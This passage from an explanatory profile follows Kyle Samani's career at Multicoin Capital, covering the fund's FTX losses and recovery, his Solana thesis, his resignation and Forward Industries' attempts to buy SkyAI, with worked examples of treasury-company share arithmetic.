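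Samani also admitted to a mistake about developers. His 2019 essay had said that they didn't want to deal with layers and shards. In 2020 he and the Solana team asked all the major financial projects on Ethereum to rebuild on Solana, and he thought every request failed. Their programmers knew Ethereum's language but had little experience with Rust, which Solana used. Solana had to attract new teams instead, and it did. Helius, which sells services to Solana developers, reports in *Solana Ecosystem Report H1 2025* that 81% of all trades on decentralized exchanges in 2024 were on Solana. That figure counts trades, not their value, but it supports Samani's view that many traders would choose one fast, cheap system.

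### Sam Bankman-Fried and FTX

The most important newcomer was Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the crypto exchange FTX. Samani told Uncommon Core about a call with Bankman-Fried and Yakovenko in July 2020 that was scheduled for half an hour but lasted two and a half hours. They discussed whether an exchange could work if its prices changed every 400 milliseconds to a second, and Bankman-Fried decided it could. That night, FTX's engineers bombarded Solana with transactions to test it. Bankman-Fried then launched Serum, which put an order book on Solana.

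Multicoin became closely tied to FTX. It traded on the exchange, owned FTX's token (FTT) and Serum's, and invested in both the American and the international company. In July 2022 Samani publicly praised FTX's risk engine, the software that closes traders' positions before their losses exceed their deposits, and disclosed Multicoin's holdings.

On November 6, 2022, Multicoin had about 13% of its hedge fund's assets on FTX, according to Blockworks' *Multicoin Lost More Than Half Its Crypto Fund’s Capital This Month*. Multicoin asked for its money back but recovered only about a quarter before FTX halted withdrawals two days later. The Block's *Multicoin Capital hit by FTX collapse* describes the letter that Samani and Jain sent to investors that day. The fund had sold all its FTT at an average of $17.79, well before the price fell to about $5, but the proceeds were among the 9.7% of the fund's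 assets stuck on FTX. Multicoin hoped that Binance would buy FTX and repay its customers in full, but the deal fell through and FTX filed for bankruptcy.

SOL was the fund's largest holding, and investors had long associated it with Bankman-Fried. It fell 32% in a day, to $18.88. According to a balance sheet described in *More trouble for Solana and other ‘Sam coins’* (Locke, 2022), FTX held $982 million in SOL, which gave other holders reason to fear a forced sale. Samani and Jain wrote that the crisis didn't impair "the thesis over our investment time horizon", because they had backed the technology and the people building on it, not one person.

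The fund lost about 55% in roughly two weeks. It lost 91.4% in 2022, according to CoinDesk's *Multicoin Capital’s Hedge Fund Lost 91.4% Last Year, Investor Letter Reveals* (2023). According to Digital Money Box's *Multicoin Expects FTX Contagion To Hold Industry In Its Grips*, Multicoin admitted placing "too much trust" in FTX and said it would no longer keep more than 48 hours' worth of trading assets on an exchange.

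One of the fund's investors thought this missed the point. In ChainCatcher's *Why do I want to redeem my investment from Multicoin?*, the investor complained that large holdings of tokens such as SOL had hurt the fund far more than FTX had, and that Multicoin hadn't promised to change that. The figures support the complaint. The fund lost 55% in early November and 91.4% over the year, so it had probably lost more than half its value before FTX failed. Money trapped on FTX accounts for only a small part of the year's loss, and limits on exchange deposits would have prevented little of it.

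### The recovery

Multicoin kept its SOL. Its hedge fund doubled in January 2023 and finished the year up 537%, bringing its gain since October 2017 to 9,281%, according to The Block's *Multicoin Capital's hedge fund has grown 9,281% since 2017, investor note shows* (2024).

An investor with $100 in the fund at the end of 2021 had $8.60 a year later. The next year's 537% gain raised that to about $55, which was still 45% below the starting amount. People who had joined in 2017 had about $94 by then for every dollar they put in. Many of the later investors couldn't have left early, because anyone who joined before December 2021 had to stay for two years.

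SOL set a record in January 2025, as Fortune notes. It reached about $290, more than 15 times its price during the FTX crisis.

### "Internet Capital Markets"

Samani published *The Solana Thesis* on January 22, 2025, when all SOL was worth about $100 billion. He wanted to show that SOL could still bring strong returns at that value. He argued that Solana would become a global marketplace for every kind of asset, including shares and bonds, and would make its money from trading and very little from payments.

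Samani called payments a "loss leader". A transaction on Solana cost about a tenth of a cent, and he calculated that even 50,000 transactions a second for a year would cost users only $1.5 billion. He rounded down slightly, since that rate comes to about 1.58 trillion transactions a year, or $1.58 billion at $0.001 each. He also wrote of the network growing to sustain 50,000 a second, the speed he had said it already supported in 2019. That earlier figure was for capacity on a test network, and more than five years later steady use at that level was still hypothetical.

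The profit was supposed to come from maximal extractable value (MEV), the money to be made by choosing or ordering the transactions in a block. Suppose a token sells for $100 on a Solana exchange when news raises its price elsewhere to $101. Whoever buys first at $100 makes a dollar, so trading bots compete to buy first by tipping the computers that produce the blocks. More trading on Solana creates more of these opportunities, so people who own and deposit SOL can earn more from them.

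As evidence, Samani cited the network's revenue of more than $800 million in the last quarter of 2024, or $3.2 billion at an annual rate, up from almost nothing a year before. That was already twice what his hypothetical payments boom would bring in. Helius reports over $550 million in revenue for January 2025 alone, and says tips made up between 42% and 66% of revenue. So Samani was right that people would pay a great deal to have their transactions processed sooner.

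But he based his annual rate on a boom. By his own account, almost no conventional assets traded on Solana yet, so the revenue came from people trading crypto tokens, and January's total included the rush to buy Donald Trump's memecoin (a token based on a joke or a celebrity). Such revenue disappears when speculators lose interest. Even if revenue stayed at $3.2 billion a year, anyone buying at a $100 billion valuation was paying for 31 years of it, so buyers needed shares and bonds to start trading on Solana.

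In the essay, Samani also praised conditional liquidity, a new feature that lets traders offer prices that bots can't take. This protects the traders from selling at $100 when the price elsewhere has risen to $101, so they can offer customers better prices. But those stale offers are one source of the MEV he was counting on. He expected better prices to benefit SOL too, presumably by attracting more trading, but he didn't estimate whether the extra trading would make up for the lost tips.

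SOL has since lost most of its value. Even after a strong summer, it was 58% below its record (Daodu, 2026, *How High Can Solana Go in 2026 After a 48% Quarter?*). It then halved in two months, from $121 on October 5 (Daodu, 2026, *Standard Chartered Says Solana Could More Than Double to $250 by December*) to $61.15 on December 6 (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Solana's 8.1% bounce to $61.15 runs against a long 2026 slide*). Solana completed the largest technical upgrade in its history during those two months, but Bitcoin was also falling, so the drop is weak evidence about the upgrade.

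| Date | Price of SOL | Multiple of the $0.04 price | Multiple of the $0.23 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022, FTX crisis | $18.88 | 472 | 82 |
| January 2025, record | about $290 | about 7,250 | about 1,260 |
| October 5, 2026 | $121 | 3,025 | 526 |
| December 6, 2026 | $61.15 | 1,529 | 266 |

At a SOL price of $61.15, the tokens that Multicoin bought privately and still holds are worth at least 266 times what it paid for them. Someone who bought at the record price, which SOL reached in the month Samani published his thesis, has lost 79%.

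## Why did he leave Multicoin's management, and what does he do now?

Samani announced on February 4, 2026 that he was stepping back from Multicoin. In a letter to investors that day, the firm said he would move from management to an advisory role and that it didn't "anticipate any disruption to the business", according to DL News' *Multicoin founder says he’s still ‘mega long’ Solana despite resignation cash out*. Tushar Jain and Brian Smith would run the firm day to day. Samani called the moment "bittersweet" and said he would take time off to explore other areas of technology while still investing his own money in crypto, cryptonewz (2026) reported. He also expected American legislation such as the Clarity Act, a bill to set rules for crypto markets, to bring in many new users.

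He left during a bad week for crypto, when Bitcoin had fallen 45% from its record and SOL was trading at about $87. *Kyle Samani Exits Multicoin* (Capozzalo and Squiffs, 2026) treated his departure as part of a wider retreat. Haseeb Qureshi of the crypto investor Dragonfly called it a sign that the industry's "wild west" era was over, but Samani replied that Qureshi was overthinking the resignation.

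Samani had a business reason to leave, although he didn't give it. In *Crypto hedge fund Split Capital winds down*, Weiss (2026) interviewed Zaheer Ebtikar, a fund manager who had returned his clients' money despite gaining about 100% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. Institutions once needed crypto funds to hold tokens for them, but now they can buy exchange-traded funds from BlackRock or Fidelity. Multicoin's hedge fund faces the same competition.

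### The deleted post

Hours before resigning, Samani gave a more personal reason in a post on X that he soon deleted. "Crypto is just fundamentally not as interesting as many crypto enthusiasts wanted," he wrote, including himself among them. "I once believed in the web3 vision. Dapps. I don't anymore." Web3 is the idea that people will own and run services such as social networks through blockchains, and dapps (decentralized applications) are the programs that would provide those services. He thought the only interesting question left was how to keep transactions confidential on a record that anyone can read.

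After resigning, he wrote that he was "still mega long SOL, mega long crypto", meaning that he had bet heavily on their prices rising. This is mostly compatible with his deleted post, although DL News called the two statements conflicting. In the deleted post he had also predicted that crypto was "going higher", and a person can doubt that anyone wants a blockchain music service while still expecting the world's shares to trade on a blockchain.

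Samani had been talking about crypto almost entirely as finance for at least a year. In December 2025 he spoke at Breakpoint, a Solana conference, about "internet capital markets", the global marketplace he had described in *The Solana Thesis*. He ranked the idea "up there with AI" in importance, according to AI-generated notes on the talk from Solana Compass. He listed four things such a marketplace needs:

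- Buyers can reach sellers on every exchange that uses it.
- No government can shut people out.
- People in every country regard it as fair.
- Each country's exchanges can keep their own trading rules.

He admitted that Solana had a problem with fairness. About 1,000 computers in 48 countries produced its blocks. He doubted that a regulator in a small country would trust a system in which the country's citizens held 0.01% of the deposited SOL. In 2021, he had told Hasu to expect ten times as many computers within five years.

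His answer was a planned upgrade that would let many computers produce blocks at once. Today someone with 0.1% of the deposited SOL produces blocks about 0.1% of the time. If Solana chose 100 producers for every turn, that person would be among them nearly 10% of the time. But each producer would handle only about a hundredth of the transactions, so the person's share of all the work would still be 0.1%. The 10% influence described in the notes is therefore an overstatement. The main benefit would be resistance to censorship, because a payment that most producers refused would soon reach one who accepted it.

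For the fourth requirement, Samani pointed to another upgrade, which would let each exchange decide which orders to handle first. For example, the London Stock Exchange could let traders cancel old offers before anyone else can take them, while still sharing buyers and sellers with the rest of Solana.

The deleted post conflicts with some of Multicoin's investments. The firm had backed Audius, a music service, and The Graph, which looks up data for dapps. Their founders are unlikely to have welcomed a managing partner's announcement that he had stopped believing in the vision. Taken literally, "dapps" also includes the exchanges and lending programs on which his case for Solana depends, though he probably meant only non-financial ones.

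Boredom is the best-supported explanation for his departure, because he described it himself just before resigning. It also fits the "shiny new object syndrome" he admitted to in his Google Glass days. But both of his known board seats are at crypto companies, and the larger commitment is to Forward Industries.

### How a treasury company works

Forward is a treasury company, which is a listed company that mainly holds a token, in this case SOL. Investors who can't or don't want to hold SOL can buy Forward's shares through an ordinary broker. Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, made the model famous with bitcoin.

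Such a company tries to increase the number of tokens behind each share. Suppose it has 100 shares and 100 tokens, or one token per share. If investors will pay the price of 1.5 tokens for a share, the company can sell 10 new shares and buy 15 tokens. It then has 115 tokens and 110 shares, and the old shareholders have gained at the expense of the new ones. If a share sells for the price of only 0.7 tokens, the same sale hurts the old shareholders, and the company would do better to buy back shares.

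| What the company does | Tokens | Shares | Tokens per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Sells 10 shares at 1.5 tokens each | 115 | 110 | 1.05 |
| Sells 10 shares at 0.7 tokens each | 107 | 110 | 0.97 |
| Buys back 10 shares at 0.7 tokens each | 93 | 90 | 1.03 |

Treasury companies can also stake their tokens, which means depositing them to help run the blockchain and earning more tokens as a reward. But exchange-traded funds threaten treasury companies, as they do hedge funds, because an investor who can get SOL through a cheap fund has little reason to pay the price of 1.5 tokens for a share backed by one.

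A company whose shares trade below the value of its tokens can still increase its tokens per share by buying a rival that trades at a larger discount. Suppose both companies have 100 shares and 100 tokens, but the buyer's shares trade at 0.8 tokens and the rival's at 0.5. The buyer offers a 20% premium, or 0.6 tokens per share, and pays in its own stock, so the rival's shareholders get three-quarters of a share for each of theirs. The buyer issues 75 shares and receives 100 tokens. The combined company has 200 tokens and 175 shares, or 1.14 tokens per share, up from 1.

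The buyer's shareholders have gained 14%. For each share they had, the rival's shareholders now hold three-quarters of a share, which has a higher market price but is backed by only 0.86 tokens, down from one. They might reasonably refuse, and ask their directors to sell the tokens and hand out the money instead.

### Forward's first year

In September 2025 Multicoin, Galaxy Digital and Jump Crypto led a $1.65 billion private investment in Forward's shares. That was more than the company's three closest competitors had raised together, according to Solana Compass' *Multicoin Capital Exits Forward Industries* (2026). Samani became Forward's chairman. By mid-January Forward held almost 7 million SOL, but SOL's price had fallen so much that the holding was worth only about $623 million when he left Multicoin.

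Forward lost $937.7 million in the nine months through June 2026. Most of this was a paper loss, since accounting rules require it to report a fall in the value of its SOL even when it hasn't sold any. It kept buying, and its holdings grew from 7.55 million SOL in June to 8.5 million by the end of its financial year in September. At the December 6 price of $61.15, those holdings would be worth about $520 million, less than a third of what investors put in.

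Forward's SOL per share, the measure that treasury companies prefer, grew at an annual rate of 36%, according to a Solana Compass headline about its June accounts. That gain was too small to offset the fall in SOL's price for shareholders. If SOL per share rises by 36% while SOL loses half its value, the SOL behind each share is worth 32% less.

A count of SOL per share also leaves out debt. Forward had only about $11 million in cash at the end of June, and by August it owed Galaxy about $120 million, with some of its SOL as security. At September's price of about $103, repaying that loan would have taken 1.2 million SOL. At $61.15, it would take almost 2 million, or 23% of the 8.5 million. Borrowing to buy SOL magnifies both gains and losses.

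On November 14 someone sent 1.88 million SOL, worth about $130 million, to Coinbase Prime, a service that stores and trades tokens for institutions. EconoTimes attributed the transfer to Forward in a headline, but it stressed the next day in *Blockchain Record Shows 1.78 Million Solana (SOL) Left Staking; Wallet Owner Unknown* (2026) that there was no evidence that the tokens had been sold. If the tokens were Forward's, the company moved more than a fifth of its SOL.

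### The pursuit of SkyAI

Forward spent much of 2026 trying to use its own shares to buy smaller treasury companies. Brera Holdings and HSDT both turned it down. Forward spent the longest pursuing SkyAI, formerly Sharps Technology, which held about 2 million SOL and planned to combine digital dollars with AI.

In June Forward offered 0.367 of its own shares, worth $1.55, for each SkyAI share, a premium of about 20%. Forward Industries (2026) said it was "disappointed and surprised" when SkyAI let the offer expire without a reply. SkyAI's board rejected it in July. In September Forward urged SkyAI's shareholders to withhold their votes from all five directors. It objected to a plan to issue new shares as pay, and to deals with companies controlled by a director's brother. The Block's *Solana treasury firm SkyAI faces board challenge from would-be acquirer Forward Industries* (2026) reports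 that Bastion Trading, which with its allies controlled 9.99% of SkyAI, also opposed the directors.

Forward made a second offer on September 15 (secwatch.observer, *FWDI proposes 50% premium acquisition of SkyAI with fixed 0.306 exchange ratio*, 2026). It was worth $2.13 a share, 50% above the market price, and SkyAI's shareholders could choose cash, Forward stock or a mixture.

The new offer was less generous than it looked. Forward's shares had risen to about $6.96 by then, so the June ratio of 0.367 would have been worth $2.55. Forward was now offering 17% fewer of its shares. More importantly, its cash price of $2.13 was well below the value of SkyAI's tokens, which was roughly $2.90 per share. That estimate divides The Block's $207 million valuation of SkyAI's SOL by the roughly 71 million shares its figures imply.

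SkyAI refused and did what the rival's shareholders might have asked for in the example above. It sold all its SOL by October 16 and offered to buy back up to 95% of its shares and warrants at about $3 each, according to Radar Digital's *SkyAI zeroes out Solana reserve and opens US$ 201 million buyback* (2026). One shareholder, Bastion, said it wouldn't sell at that price, but $3 in cash was 41% more than Forward had offered. SkyAI got an average of $107.51 for the SOL it had sold by October 14, and SOL's price has since fallen by 43%.

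Forward was right that SkyAI's shares were undervalued, but its offers would have given its own shareholders much of the gain from the low price. Its pursuit of SkyAI also backfired for SOL holders, because tokens it had wanted to keep off the market were released onto it.

Edge One Capital (2026), an outside investor, announced on July 1 that it had built "a significant stake" in Forward, and published a letter to the company's directors and managers.

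### Samani's stake in Forward

When he resigned, Samani said he would redeem his stake in Multicoin's main fund in kind, taking Forward shares and warrants (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price) instead of dollars. He expected this to "substantially increase" his exposure to Forward, so the "cash out" in DL News' headline is misleading.

According to Solana Compass, the redemption went ahead in late April and early May 2026, when Multicoin's fund transferred 1,783,519 shares and 4,458,796 warrants to Lemmings Holdings, through which Samani holds them. The filing valued the shares at $4.43 each and the warrants at $3.91, so the whole stake was worth about $25.3 million at the time. More than two-thirds of that was in warrants, which can become worthless if Forward's share price falls far enough.

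This accounts for only part of Multicoin's exit from Forward. In March, six months after leading the investment, the fund had already sold 6,164,324 shares, more than three-quarters of its total, back to Forward for $27.4 million. Samani chose to keep his own money in the company.

Forward borrowed from Galaxy to pay for those shares. Samani had a conflict of interest, since he chaired the buyer and still had money in the fund that was selling. Forward paid $4.44 a share, almost the same price at which he received his own shares a few weeks later, so there is no obvious sign that he favored either side. Whether the purchase was good for Forward's other shareholders depends on whether each share was backed by more than $4.44 of SOL, after debts.

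### Backpack, AI and the December transfers

On September 2, 2026, Samani took a second board seat, at Backpack US, the American arm of a crypto exchange, and hinted at significant changes to its products (Solana Compass, *Multicoin Capital Co-Founder Kyle Samani Joins Backpack US Board of Directors*). The appointment fits his argument that Solana needs conventional assets to trade on it. Backpack Securities has also helped bring Forward's stock to Solana as tokens that holders can exchange one for one for real shares.

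Weiss wrote in April that Samani had left Multicoin to invest in sectors beyond crypto, but Samani has given little public indication of which ones. When he compared internet capital markets with AI in December 2025, he was commenting on the importance of both, not making a forecast about AI. He doesn't appear to have made any sustained public statement about AI safety.

In early December 2026, two Solana accounts, kylesamani.sol and dogeftw.sol, drew attention to Samani's personal holdings. Over 10 days, they sent 811,719 SOL, worth about $53.1 million, to the trading firms FalconX and Wintermute, according to EconoTimes' *Wallets dogeftw.sol and kylesamani.sol Move 811,719 Solana (SOL)* (2026). The article, dated December 7, still describes him as Forward's chairman.

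The account names are weak evidence that the tokens were his. Anyone can register an unclaimed .sol name, even one that refers to someone else, and EconoTimes gives only a combined total for the two accounts. A transfer to a trading firm doesn't prove a sale either, because customers also send such firms tokens to lend or use as security for a loan. If Samani did sell SOL on this scale, that would count against his claim to be "mega long". American directors have to report trades in their own company's shares, but that rule doesn't cover tokens they own personally, so Forward's shareholders can follow his stake in the company more easily than his position in SOL.
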